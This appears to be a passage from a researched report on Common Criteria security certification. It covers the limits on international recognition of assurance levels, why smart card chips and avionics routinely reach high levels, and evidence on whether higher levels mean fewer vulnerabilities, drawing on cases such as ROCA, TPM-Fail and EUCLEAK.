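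Article 3 makes an exception for classified information. A government considering a product to protect such information "may decline, in respect of that application only, to recognise a certificate". The ministry from the earlier example could therefore accept a foreign EAL4 certificate for a diode in an ordinary office but require its own evaluation of the same model for its secret network. Governments could also make separate agreements about sensitive systems. The buyers most likely to want an upper level could thus ignore foreign certificates, and a higher ceiling would not have changed that. The arrangement is also not legally binding, so a vendor cannot sue a government that refuses a certificate.

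A new version of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) took effect on 8 September 2014. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, it covers requirements up to EAL2, plus those for handling reported flaws. The exception is for products that follow a collaborative protection profile, which government agencies, vendors and laboratories from several countries write together and which can include requirements up to EAL4. Certificates issued before the new version took effect kept their old recognition, and evaluations already under way had until September 2017 to finish under the old rules.

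Other members still recognise a certificate above the ceiling, but only as if it had been issued at the ceiling. Germany certified Arbit's data diode at EAL7 in 2021, but Japan is committed to recognising that certificate only up to EAL2. A Japanese agency may read the certification report and decide to trust the assurance above that level.

### Methods, skills and secrets

Mutual recognition stopped at EAL4 partly because there was no agreed method for evaluating products above it. The standard sets out what evaluators must establish, and a companion manual, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (1999), explains how. The manual came out nine months before the CCRA text. It covers EAL1 to EAL4 and "does not provide guidance for EALs 5 through 7". *CC Documentation*, a page from the American scheme, describes this shared method as the basis on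 which members agreed to recognise each other's results. Without a shared method, a German and a Canadian laboratory could check a formal model for EAL6 in quite different ways.

The gap in the evaluation manual closed slowly. In *Scheme note 11* (2013), the Swedish certification body CSEC noted that the manual still had no method for the grade of vulnerability analysis that EAL6 and EAL7 require. It told its laboratories to use the method for the grade below and assume a stronger attacker. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) includes detailed instructions for the formal model, which require the evaluator to rerun the developer's proofs and confirm that the results are identical. For the formal functional specification, which only EAL7 requires, it gives no general guidance and refers evaluators to their national scheme.

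The missing method explains the ceiling set in 2000 fairly well, but it can't explain the drop to EAL2, since by 2014 the manual had covered EAL3 and EAL4 for fifteen years. Members also had to trust the people who used the manual. According to the CCRA text, no written criteria can cover every case, and evaluators will often need expert judgement. A government that accepts a foreign certificate therefore relies on the judgement of a laboratory it did not choose. Membership grew from five countries in 1998 to 31 by 2023, according to a NIAP brochure from that year. Each member accepts the certificates of every country that issues them, so a cautious government will want a ceiling low enough for the least skilled certification body to manage. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) inferred that some countries no longer trusted others' certificates up to the levels they had once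 accepted.

Secrecy probably mattered too. A government that plans to protect secrets with a product has good reason to have its own people look for the most difficult attacks on it, as the NSA did above EAL4, and to keep the results to itself.

### The 2012 vision and its critics

On 17 September 2012, the CCRA's management committee agreed in Paris on a "vision statement" that led to the lower ceiling. The committee wanted collaborative profiles to replace general levels, with tests specific enough for laboratories in different countries to reach the same result. It also wanted to make ordinary commercial products more secure without much effect on their price or availability, and an evaluation that takes one or two years does not fit that aim well. According to CCRA (2012), every member agreed that the profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable. Two members objected to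 the EAL2 limit for everything else.

The testing company atsec objected too, though it presumably earns more from deeper evaluations. In atsec's *The Price to Pay* (2012), the evaluator Rasma Mozuraite Araby argued that recognition lets many governments share the cost of an evaluation, and that the new rules would deny this benefit to any agency with unusual needs. An agency that wanted a higher level than the profile offered, or an extra security function, would have to go outside the arrangement. The same product might then need several evaluations to meet identical requirements in different countries. A product too new to have a profile could get recognition only up to EAL2.

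Helmut Kurth, also of atsec, supported the idea of collaborative profiles but argued in *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013) that vague methods and poor oversight of laboratories and certification bodies made the foundations too weak. Kurth complained that the committee had known about these problems since 2008. Kurth had spent 18 months helping to write a profile for operating systems. The group agreed fairly easily on what an operating system should do, but could hardly agree on how evaluators should examine one. Asked whether evaluators could read the source code of an open-source product, one national scheme at first said no, arguing that this would make evaluations impossible to compare. A year after the vision statement, the Common Criteria portal listed 119 protection profiles, and none of them was collaborative.

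Kurth's complaint about the lack of profiles no longer holds, because collaborative profiles have since appeared. One for network devices came out in 2015, and the network device profile was the most common in North America in 2024. The disk encryption group was still revising its profiles in late 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025).

Finding a new flaw in source code often depends on one evaluator's insight, which makes it hard for other laboratories to reproduce. The committee mostly chose tests that every competent laboratory could repeat. That makes sense for a recognition agreement, because a government can hardly rely on a foreign result that its own laboratory might not be able to repeat, but it doesn't necessarily make the products more secure.

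Araby's point about cost depends on how many agencies wanted more than the profiles offered. If only a few did, cheaper evaluations for everyone else could easily save more than those few had to spend. By then the American government, a very large buyer, was not asking for any level.

### Why the United States dropped levels

NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on levels in 2013. Black Box, which sells certified switches, says this was because each vendor had been choosing its own security requirements, which made similar products hard to compare. Suppose two firewalls both have EAL4 certificates. One vendor's security target covers logins and traffic filtering, while the other's also covers remote administration and software updates. The laboratories may have worked equally hard on both, but a buyer who sees only "EAL4" cannot tell that nobody examined the first firewall's updates.

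The American solution is exact conformance, the rule that a product must match its profile with nothing missing or added. According to atsec, the rule had already been part of the standard for less than a year before version 3.1 dropped it in 2006.

This is a strong argument for common requirements but a weaker one for abandoning levels, because a certificate can include both common requirements and a level, as European chip certificates usually do. Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through certification, argues in *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* that the American profiles are different rather than less secure. The profiles' tests do suit each type of product better than a general level can. But exact conformance means that a vendor with a formal proof of its design gets no credit for it on an American certificate.

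NIAP has since tightened its rules on scope. atsec reports that a policy NIAP revised in February 2025 requires profiles to include a product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". This addresses Patel's complaint about certificates that leave out the features people use. The EALs don't prevent such omissions, because even at EAL7 the vendor can exclude those features from the evaluation.

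### Europe's higher ceilings

European governments at first set no limit on the levels they would recognise among themselves. The Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS), a committee of European officials, extended its agreement on the older ITSEC criteria to the Common Criteria in April 1999. SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (1999) sets no limit on the level, though it has the same exception for classified information as the CCRA. According to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*, members recognised certificates up to EAL7 from France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and from the Netherlands after January 2009.

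| Agreement | In effect | Ceiling for most products | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOG-IS, version 2 | 1999–2010 | EAL7, from three or four certification bodies | None needed |
| CCRA, first version | 2000–2014 | EAL4 | None |
| SOG-IS, version 3 | From 2010 | EAL4 | EAL7 for smart cards and similar devices |
| CCRA, second version | From 2014 | EAL2 | EAL4 under a collaborative profile |

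France, Germany and the United Kingdom accepted each other's evaluations up to EAL7 while limiting recognition under the CCRA to EAL4. The Common Criteria manual had the same gap under both agreements, although the Europeans also had an older manual for ITSEC. This suggests that a larger group of governments needed a complete shared method more than a few that knew each other's evaluators well, who could do without one.

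SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) lowered the European limit on general recognition to EAL4 and allows higher levels only in specified "technical domains". The first domain covered smart cards and similar devices, whose buyers had particular reasons to want the upper levels. A later one covered hardware in a protective casing that detects tampering.

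A certification body has to prove its skill separately for each domain. It can apply only after more than a year of recognition at EAL4 and at least three recognised certificates. Experts from other member states then observe one or more of its evaluations. The committee can also send inspectors to the body and its laboratories, and ask them to look for vulnerabilities in products of its choosing. In September 2014 BSI accepted EAL4 certificates from seven foreign bodies, but upper-level smart card certificates from only four of them, excluding those of Italy, Norway and Sweden.

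The new rule did not help products outside the domains. Fox-IT's older data diode received its Dutch certificate at EAL7 in June 2010, about two months after the change. Germany would have recognised the certificate in full if it had been issued in March. Because a data diode is not a smart card, Germany was committed to recognising the certificate only up to EAL4.

### From SOG-IS to the EUCC

The EUCC, which has applied since February 2025, turned this agreement between agencies into EU law. It takes over the procedures and technical documents of the SOG-IS agreement. Certificates are graded "substantial" or "high", depending on how thoroughly the evaluators searched for vulnerabilities.

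| EUCC grade | Grade of vulnerability analysis | Levels that require this analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 or 2 | EAL1 to EAL3 |
| High | 3, 4 or 5 | EAL4 to EAL7 |

The cheaper diode in the earlier example had a weakness rated at 17 points, which is acceptable at EAL4 but not at EAL5. The "high" category is broad enough that a product with that weakness could still earn a "high" certificate, so a buyer worried about capable attackers also has to check the grade of the vulnerability analysis.

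The regulation also keeps the technical domains. A vendor can normally get an analysis at grade 4 or 5 only if its product belongs to a domain or follows a protection profile on an official list. Other products need an exception, which the rules allow only in unusual and well-justified cases. A company that wanted EAL7 for a new data diode would probably have to request an exception.

In late 2026 the EUCC and the CCRA are both in use. Every EU country must recognise an EUCC certificate at either grade, although governments keep control over how they protect their own secrets. EU law has no force in Canada or Japan, so recognition there still depends on the CCRA, which has a lower ceiling. The CCRA also approves certification bodies one at a time, after other members have watched them work, so a new body that meets the EU's rules does not automatically qualify.

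Eurosmart (2023), the industry association for smart cards and secure chips, called international recognition "a significant uncertainty" and asked EU countries to stay in the CCRA until the EUCC had an equivalent. Those countries have stayed, and Cyprus joined in August 2025, six months after the EUCC took effect, as a country that accepts certificates but does not issue them.

A vendor that wants to sell everywhere may now need to satisfy two or three sets of rules. Suppose a German company has a "high" certificate at EAL4 for a firewall. All EU countries have to recognise it, and other CCRA members have promised to treat it as EAL2. The certificate is not enough for an American agency that wants the firewall for a national security system, because the agency needs a product that matches an approved profile exactly.

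### Whether the ceiling caused the low demand

The ceiling can't have caused the original lack of interest in high assurance. Honeywell failed to sell its A1 system in the 1980s, and Digital cancelled its own in 1990, years before the CCRA existed. Governments more likely wrote a shared evaluation method for the levels vendors were using, then set the ceiling where that method ended.

Between 1999 and 2010, all the SOG-IS countries recognised French, German and British certificates at EAL7, which provides a rough test of whether the recognition ceiling was the main obstacle. If it had been, some vendors should have sought these certificates for products other than chips. Yet none of the EAL7 products identified earlier came from a European scheme in those years. The only one from that period was Tenix's diode, which the American scheme certified in 2005, when the CCRA recognised nothing above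 EAL4. Several EAL7 certificates have never been matched to a product, so there may be exceptions. The test is also limited because Europe was a smaller market than the whole CCRA, and defence agencies could still refuse foreign certificates.

Mutual recognition also seems to have mattered little for the products that reached EAL7. Fox-IT, Arbit and ProvenRun, the maker of ProvenCore, all obtained EAL7 certificates after Europe lowered its ceiling for mutual recognition. They must have expected customers who cared about the evaluation itself or about their own government's approval.

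The ceiling probably did influence vendors at the lower levels. Outside France, Germany and the Netherlands, certification bodies issued 38 certificates at EAL1 to EAL3 in 2024 and 15 at EAL4 or above. A vendor with no special reason to go higher would stop near the ceiling. EAL4's share of all certificates also fell, from roughly 35% in 1999–2014 to 18% in 2015–2019, as the lower ceiling took effect. But the ceiling can't account for the whole decline, because the American scheme was dropping levels at about the same time and the number of EAL2 certificates later fell too.

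Low demand and the ceiling on recognition probably reinforced each other. With few evaluations above EAL4, most certification bodies had little chance to learn how to do them, and governments had little reason to write a shared method or trust each other's results. The lack of recognition gave vendors another reason not to ask for such evaluations. Smart card chips were an exception because their buyers kept asking for high levels, which gave a few European bodies enough practice to convince the others.

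The EUCC may eventually provide better evidence of whether the limit on recognition discourages higher evaluations, since it obliges all EU countries to accept certificates that most of the world will not recognise in full. If makers of firewalls and operating systems still stay at EAL4, the limit will be a less likely explanation, but it can't be ruled out, because the EUCC's own restrictions make the most demanding vulnerability analysis hard to obtain for those products.

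## Where were the upper levels routinely reached, and why there?

Smart card chips are the clearest exception to the weak demand for high assurance. Honeywell struggled to sell an A1 computer, but Infineon and NXP sell EAL6 chips every year. A good explanation of Honeywell's difficulty should also account for the chip makers' sales.

### The layers of a card

Several companies may have worked on the chip in an electronic passport. The bottom layer is the hardware, which includes a processor, memories, a random number generator and sensors that detect tampering. The chip maker usually adds firmware, such as a loader for installing software later. The layers above are a library of cryptographic functions and an operating system, often Java Card, which runs small programs called applets. One applet communicates with the border guard's passport reader.

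In conference slides on smart card certification, Slegers describes a chip that keeps outsiders away from its data, a library that doesn't leak keys, and a Java Card system that protects applets from one another. Each layer relies on the one below. The applets determine whether the same stack becomes a passport, a signature card, a travel card or a payment card.

A chip's certificate covers only the bottom of this stack. The laboratory examines how the maker designs and manufactures the chip, and sometimes how the maker packages it. If the card software later sends out a secret key by mistake, the chip may still have met every claim in its security target.

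### One chip certificate, many cards

If a laboratory evaluated each finished card as a whole, it would have to examine the same chip again for every new applet. ENISA's *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024) explains that the industry wanted to evaluate a platform once and use it for several applications and customers. This led to composite evaluation, in which the laboratory evaluating the upper layer builds on the lower layer's certificate.

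The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024), a European rulebook, specifies who receives which evidence. The chip's laboratory writes a special report for reuse. This report goes to the card's laboratory and certification body, but not to the company that writes the card software. That company gets the chip's security target and user guidance. The card's laboratory then checks that the software is compatible with the chip's design and searches for vulnerabilities in the combination.

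The report for reuse can be at most 18 months old when the card's laboratory submits its attack results. If a card has several certified layers, the limit applies to the oldest report. A certification body can also demand new tests earlier if somebody discovers a better attack. A chip maker whose customers keep launching cards therefore has to keep its evaluation up to date, which probably helps explain why chips account for so many certificates.

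The same family of passport software can also be reused on different platforms. Certificates listed by sec-certs cover cryptovision's ePasslet Suite on an NXP platform in 2023 and on an Infineon platform in 2025.

The savings can be large. Suppose a chip evaluation costs $1 million and evaluating the software for one card costs $200,000. Certifying twenty cards on the same chip would cost $5 million. If laboratories had to repeat the chip evaluation for each card, it would cost $24 million.

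The Common Criteria's other method for combining separately evaluated products only covers attackers with up to Enhanced-Basic attack potential, but composite evaluation has no such limit. Composite evaluation has been part of the standard since 2022, and vendors can in principle use it for any product that contains a certified component, so its unavailability no longer explains why other products stay at EAL4.

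### An attacker with the card in hand

A card maker can't assume that its product will stay in a locked room, as a firewall vendor can with the administrator's console. According to the *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales, 2025), there is typically no control over the chip or its surroundings once the product is in use. A thief can take the card to a workshop, and so can its legitimate owner, who might want to add money to a travel card without paying.

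An attacker who has the card can interfere with its hardware while correct software is running. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2018) describes an attack on a routine that copies part of the memory to the output and stops at a set point. If the attacker disturbs the chip just as the processor checks whether to stop, the routine may continue and output the rest of the memory. The program has no bug for a code reviewer to find. Equipment for injecting such faults can cost less than $500.

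Laboratories test for these attacks by attempting them. They first run simple test programs on the chip while varying the strength and length of the disturbance. A weak disturbance has no effect and a strong one resets the chip, so they look for settings in between that make it miscalculate. Then they attack the real software with an automated setup that can run for days. They rate the effort of both developing an attack and repeating it, because an attack that takes an expert months to develop may be quick to use on the next card.

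Chip laboratories also use their own version of the attack potential scale, which ANSSI (2026) describes as more demanding than the default version for software and other products. "High" attack potential on a chip certificate is therefore a stricter standard than on an operating system certificate.

### What buyers require

The chip makers' profile sets the minimum at EAL4 with three additions. The maker must justify the security of its development sites, have procedures for handling reported flaws, and pass grade 5 vulnerability analysis, which is otherwise required only from EAL6 up. The table compares these requirements with those for the main products built on such chips.

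| Product | Minimum | What makes vendors meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Security chip | EAL4 with the three additions | Card makers need a certified chip for composite evaluation |
| Passport holding fingerprints | EAL4 with stricter site security, more detailed testing and grade 5 vulnerability analysis | Government purchasing; EU law requires secure storage |
| Signature card | EAL4 with grade 5 vulnerability analysis | EU law on electronic signatures |
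| Tachograph card, which records a lorry driver's hours | EAL4 with more detailed testing and grade 5 vulnerability analysis | EU law on road transport |
| Bank card | No EAL | Card networks' rules, through a scheme run by their joint body EMVCo |

EU law on signatures gives vendors a particularly clear reason to seek a certificate, because an electronic signature automatically has the legal effect of a handwritten one only if the signer used a certified device. Banks' requirements come through contracts instead. However, the *Composition Model* from GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips, lets vendors reuse results between EMVCo's scheme and the Common Criteria, so one chip design can serve both banks and passport printers.

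Every level in the table is EAL4. These buyers want protection against the strongest attacker on the scale, but their profiles don't require the semiformal design of EAL5 or the formal model of EAL6. The chip makers argue in their profile that EAL4 gives evaluators the source code and low-level design they need to judge resistance to sophisticated attacks. BSI's *Security IC Platform Protection Profile with Augmentation Packages* (2014), the certification of the previous version, lists the same minimum level and grade of vulnerability analysis.

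The composite rules may partly explain why so many chips have EAL5 or EAL6. Under these rules, a chip's level must normally be at least as high as the finished card's. If one customer wants an EAL6 card, the chip maker needs an EAL6 chip, even if all its other customers would accept EAL4. Makers may also be matching their competitors or responding to tenders that require more than the profile does. We can't tell from the profiles alone which of these reasons matters most.

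Going higher is also easier if the maker can limit the formal model that EAL6 requires. *Security IC Platform Multi-assurance PP-Configurations* (2025), from Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales, now supplies the kind of profile for chips that ENISA had found missing. It requires formal models only for selected functions, such as authentication, loaders, memory access control and the limits on factory test features. These functions mostly enforce rules about who may do what and when, which are much easier to express mathematically than a shield's resistance to a laser.

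Thales has gone further with one small part of a card, the virtual machine of its MultiApp Java Card platform. ANSSI certified the virtual machine of version 5.1 at EAL7 in February 2026. The evaluation covered only the interpreter, which executes the applets' instructions, while the whole platform has EAL6+. A second certificate from ANSSI (2026) covers the virtual machine of version 5.0, also at EAL7. The only other products already known at that level were data diodes and a small operating system. Neither Thales evaluation follows a protection profile, so the demand for EAL7 did not come from one.

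### Which explanations fit

The best-documented reason for evaluating chips so rigorously is that an attacker can physically hold the device, since the protection profile itself cites sophisticated attacks to justify grade 5 vulnerability analysis. But this explains the attack testing better than the assurance level, because a chip can pass the same attack tests with EAL4 design documents.

Stable requirements also seem to matter. The minimum for chips barely changed between 2014 and 2025. Eurosmart (2026) presented the new profile as an update for the 2022 standard, and a further revision will incorporate requirements from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A company starting a chip design can reasonably expect the profile, or a close successor, to exist when it finishes. By contrast, the NSA withdrew the profile for separation kernels after about four years.

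Small size and a stable function make high levels feasible, but they don't create demand. Separation kernels have both, yet hardly any reached EAL6. Size still appears to limit how far a vendor will go, since Thales chose EAL7 for the interpreter and EAL6+ for the platform.

Chip makers' huge sales volumes are a plausible but poorly documented reason. If extra evidence costs $2 million, it adds two cents to the price of each chip in a run of 100 million, but would add about $67,000 to each of 30 Honeywell machines. Testing this explanation would require sales figures for each certified design and the level its maker chose.

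The specialised laboratories make evaluations easier to obtain. In jtsec's figures for 2024, which cover all types of product, the five busiest laboratory groups handled 216 of 382 certificates, including 81 handled by SGS Brightsight. But laboratories would have had little reason to buy lasers and train specialists without a steady supply of chips to attack, so they probably grew because of the demand and then helped to sustain it.

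Card buyers may also have a stronger financial motive to pay for security than operating system buyers. The chip profile treats cloning as the most serious concern, and a bank whose cards are cloned may have to refund its customers. The hospital in the earlier example had less reason to pay because its patients bore part of the loss. This explanation is consistent with cards routinely reaching the upper levels, but confirming it would take evidence from banks' purchasing decisions.

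### Avionics and level A

Avionics software has a demanding top level that vendors routinely meet, even though they lack two advantages of chips, high sales volume and small size. An airliner model sells in the hundreds or thousands, and its software can be very large.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has five levels, from A to E. Engineers analyse what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or malfunctioned, then assign the software a level based on the worst failure it could contribute to, rather than on the vendor's budget.

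| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives someone independent must check | Code coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

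Ferreira and colleagues give passenger entertainment as an example of level E. A typical level A function is controlling an airliner's engines or flight surfaces.

Level A has a stricter coverage rule than the levels below it. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if there is weight on the wheels and either the wheels are spinning or the altimeter reads nearly zero. One test in which it allows reverse thrust could execute every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a test in which it blocks reverse thrust. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests. Real programs contain thousands of such decisions, and the developer also has to trace each piece of code back to a requirement.

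Level A does not require formal proof, so it is not equivalent to EAL7. Ferreira and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who said that the standard allows formal methods but that developers rarely use them because of the expense.

Aviation vendors can't avoid certification. One interviewee said that a company that withholds evidence doesn't get its certificate. Evaluators start early in a project, which may last three to five years, and they visit about three times a year, more often for critical software. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators often arrive after the product is finished, when fixing a design flaw is expensive and a sale may depend on the certificate.

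The number of airliners in service is good evidence that level A is routine, although no public register lists avionics software by level as the Common Criteria portal does for its products. Airbus and Boeing delivered more than 1,100 airliners in 2024, and modern airliners depend on software for functions such as engine control, whose failure could be catastrophic. Regulators would not have let these aircraft carry passengers without approving that software under DO-178C or an earlier version.

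A level based on severity is reliable only if the severity is judged correctly. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS, a 737 MAX system that could push the nose down, as less than catastrophic in normal flight. Two crashes involving the system killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

The comparison suggests that vendors can routinely meet a demanding level without enormous sales or tiny programs. Avionics and chip vendors both know the requirements before they start designing and can expect them to last. But the functions of both products also change slowly, so these two cases can't show whether a firm requirement would work equally well for software that changes every week.

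### Reliability and resistance to attack

DO-178C is mainly about preventing accidents, and a product can be extremely reliable without being secure. For example, a program might work for every 64-bit input except one. Random testing at a million inputs a second would probably take hundreds of thousands of years to find that input, but an attacker who has read the code can enter it on the first try.

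Redundancy has the same weakness. If two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, the chance of both failing in a given hour is one in ten billion. But if both run the same flawed software, an attacker may be able to crash them together, so the calculation no longer applies.

Safety and security can require opposite responses to the same problem. The chip profile requires a chip to work correctly within set limits of voltage, temperature and other conditions, and to prevent its own operation outside them. Shutting down protects a bank card's keys when someone tampers with its power supply, but a flight computer that shut down in mid-air could cause the accident that level A is meant to prevent.

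For these reasons, evidence of reliability can support a security evaluation but can't replace it. INTEGRITY-178B had already met level A, but NSA staff still attacked it themselves before it received its EAL6+ certificate.

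## Does a higher level mean a more secure product?

Products at higher levels have had about as many public vulnerabilities as products at lower levels, but somewhat less severe ones. This result excludes smart cards, so it mostly describes products at EAL4 or below, and it may reflect differences in the kinds of product more than in their evaluations. There are no comparable statistics for chips at the upper levels, only a few well-documented failures.

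### Matching certificates to known flaws

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known flaws and the product versions they affect. The database doesn't mention certificates, so the team wrote a program to compare its product names with certificate titles. The vendor and main version number had to match, and the rest of the name had to be similar. When two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand, 89% of the matches were right.

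The program linked 3,114 vulnerabilities to 362 certificates. The team then excluded smart cards and tested whether more strictly evaluated products had fewer or milder vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. The table gives some of the rank correlations. A value of −1 would mean that vulnerabilities always fell as the requirement rose, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
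|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 (may be chance) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (may be chance) | −0.33 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Version control | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Handling of reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The level had no reliable link with the number of vulnerabilities, but it had a real but modest correlation with their average severity. The correlation of −0.28 means that the level accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the severity rankings. Only products with at least one vulnerability have an average severity, and the reported significance suggests that this comparison included fewer than 200 certificates.

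Version control has one of the strongest links with severity, although it is hard to see how keeping track of builds would make a flaw less severe. The link more likely exists because the requirements rise together from level to level, or because careful vendors do well on all of them.

Differences between products could hide a real effect of assurance level or create a false one. Suppose EAL4 halved the number of flaws per line of code compared with EAL2. An operating system at EAL4 with a hundred times as much code as a switch at EAL2 would still have fifty times as many flaws. Popular products also attract more researchers. Many people look for flaws in Windows, but perhaps nobody looks for them in a specialised encryption device, so it would have no reported flaws whatever its level.

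Product type might explain the severity result. Flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network tend to have higher severity scores, and network devices tend to have lower assurance levels. A higher level might therefore appear to reduce severity when it only indicates the type of product the vendor makes.

The vulnerability counts also depend on how flaws were reported and matched to products. The program found a matching product record for only 13% of certificates and counted the rest as having no vulnerabilities. It also counted flaws in parts of a product outside the target of evaluation. Vendors with stricter procedures for handling reported flaws had slightly more vulnerabilities, perhaps because they publish more of them.

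Leaving out smart cards removed most of the products at EAL5 and above, so these correlations provide little evidence about the upper levels. The exclusion was justified because the smart card industry rarely reports flaws to the database, which contained only two distinct vulnerabilities that matched smart card certificates.

An earlier comparison suggests that a vendor's behaviour after certification may matter more than the level. Kaluvuri and colleagues looked at databases with EAL4+ certificates and found known flaws in 85% of those outside the standard's maintenance procedure, but in only 25% of those under it. All of them had the same level, so the level doesn't explain the difference, but the vendors' diligence or the products' age could. Kaluvuri and colleagues didn't establish whether the flaws affected the evaluated configurations.

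No later study seems to have repeated the comparison by level. In October 2026 Patel still pointed readers to the sec-certs work for the rates of such failures.

### Flaws in certified chips and software

Individual cases show what evaluators have missed, but not how often. The table also includes a worm that infected Windows, although the evaluators may not have missed anything they had agreed to look for.

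| Case | Product | Level | What went wrong | Inside the evaluated claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA, 2017 | Infineon chips and cards built on them | EAL5+ | A pattern in the keys made them guessable | Yes |
| Minerva, 2019 | Athena IDProtect smart card | EAL4 with grade 5 vulnerability analysis | Signing times revealed the key | Yes for the card, no for the code library it used |
| TPM-Fail, 2019 | STMicroelectronics trusted platform module | EAL4+ | Signing times revealed the key | Yes |
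| EUCLEAK, 2024 | Infineon chips | Up to EAL6+ | Electromagnetic signals revealed the key | Yes |
| Blaster, 2003 | Windows 2000 | EAL4+ | A worm spread over the internet | No, because the profile assumed such attackers away |

ROCA was a flaw in how an Infineon library generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, and the library chose primes with a hidden pattern that let an attacker work out some private keys from the public ones alone. The library was part of the certified chips, whose evaluators had assumed an attacker with High attack potential.

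Composite evaluation lets card makers build on a chip's certificate, so the flaw also spread from chips to cards. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those. Even so, people had trouble working out which products had the flaw. In June 2017 an Austrian organisation sent an incident report to all EU members, but it named a card maker instead of Infineon. Estonia's identity card used a different certified chip with the same library, and the government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections with online voting.

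Minerva and TPM-Fail both concern ECDSA, which signs data using a new secret random number each time. In the affected products, signing time depended slightly on that number. An attacker who timed enough signatures could calculate the private key.

In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2020) extracted a key from the STMicroelectronics chip using fewer than 40,000 timing measurements. According to the researchers' Q&A, reproduced in Nexus Decode's *TPM–Fail* (2019), the protection profile had specifically addressed this kind of attack. The evaluators therefore clearly missed something they were supposed to check. STMicroelectronics later worked with the evaluation laboratory and the French certification body on certified firmware updates (*Information on ECDSA signature generation*).

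Responsibility for Minerva is less obvious. ANSSI (2012) had certified the Athena card at EAL4 with the highest grade of vulnerability analysis. The card used an Atmel code library that had its own certificate. CRoCS's *Minerva*, the researchers' page, notes that the library's security target listed both "secure" and "fast" signature functions. The fast ones had no protection against an attacker who measured the chip. CIRCL's *CVE-2019-15809*, the vulnerability record, says the card used the fast ones. The library's certificate was accurate, but the card maker apparently chose the wrong function, and the card's evaluators didn't catch it.

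### Fourteen years of evaluations

EUCLEAK is the most troubling of these cases because so many evaluations missed it. Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found that another Infineon library varied in how long it took to compute one step of an ECDSA signature. The chip disguised the secret number by multiplying it by a random one, but the random number was too short to hide it. An attacker would have to open the device, hold a probe over the chip for a few minutes, and take up to a day to recover the key. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a small device people use to log in to websites.

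According to *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), a set of conference slides, the affected chip families received 77 certification reports and 27 maintenance reports over about 14 years. The evaluations used grade 4 or 5 vulnerability analysis. According to an earlier talk by Roche, Infineon advertised one of these families as suitable for certification up to EAL6+.

The evaluators had access to the library's source code and Roche did not, but he worked on and off for two years on a single function, while a laboratory has to cover a whole chip in much less time. One German laboratory, TÜViT, carried out all 77 evaluations, and laboratories reuse earlier results when they evaluate a new version, so the evaluations were not independent searches. A second laboratory might have found the flaw sooner, or it might have made the same assumption about the disguise.

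Infineon developed a longer value to mask the secret number. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI then issued new certificates for three updated trusted platform modules and found that German identity cards were not vulnerable. For the oldest chip family, Roche's slides list no repaired library, and a July 2024 certificate for that family excludes all the cryptographic libraries. That certificate may be correct, but it doesn't help a customer who still uses the old library.

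NinjaLab still advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, because logging in without one exposes them to phishing, a far more common attack. To exploit EUCLEAK in a certified chip, an attacker must steal the device, buy expensive equipment and learn a difficult technique. The chip's evaluation may have helped rule out easier attacks even though it didn't rule out this one.

### Windows 2000 and the friendly user

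Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had reached EAL4. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in a 2003 essay that buyers should look at the protection profile before the level. The profile used for Windows 2000 was meant to serve a well-managed, "non-hostile" community of users and to protect against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security.

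The profile also applied to networked systems only if the whole network was under the same management and the same constraints, according to the text quoted in TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005). A computer connected to the internet doesn't meet that condition. The certificate therefore offered little reason to expect protection from the Blaster worm, which spread between such computers in August 2003 through a flaw in several versions of Windows, including Windows 2000.

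Defenders of the certificate mostly agreed about its limits. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) argued that the certificate showed Windows 2000 was "securable", meaning that an administrator could make it secure. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people often overstated what a level means. By 2007 NIAP was warning buyers not to judge a product's security by its level alone.

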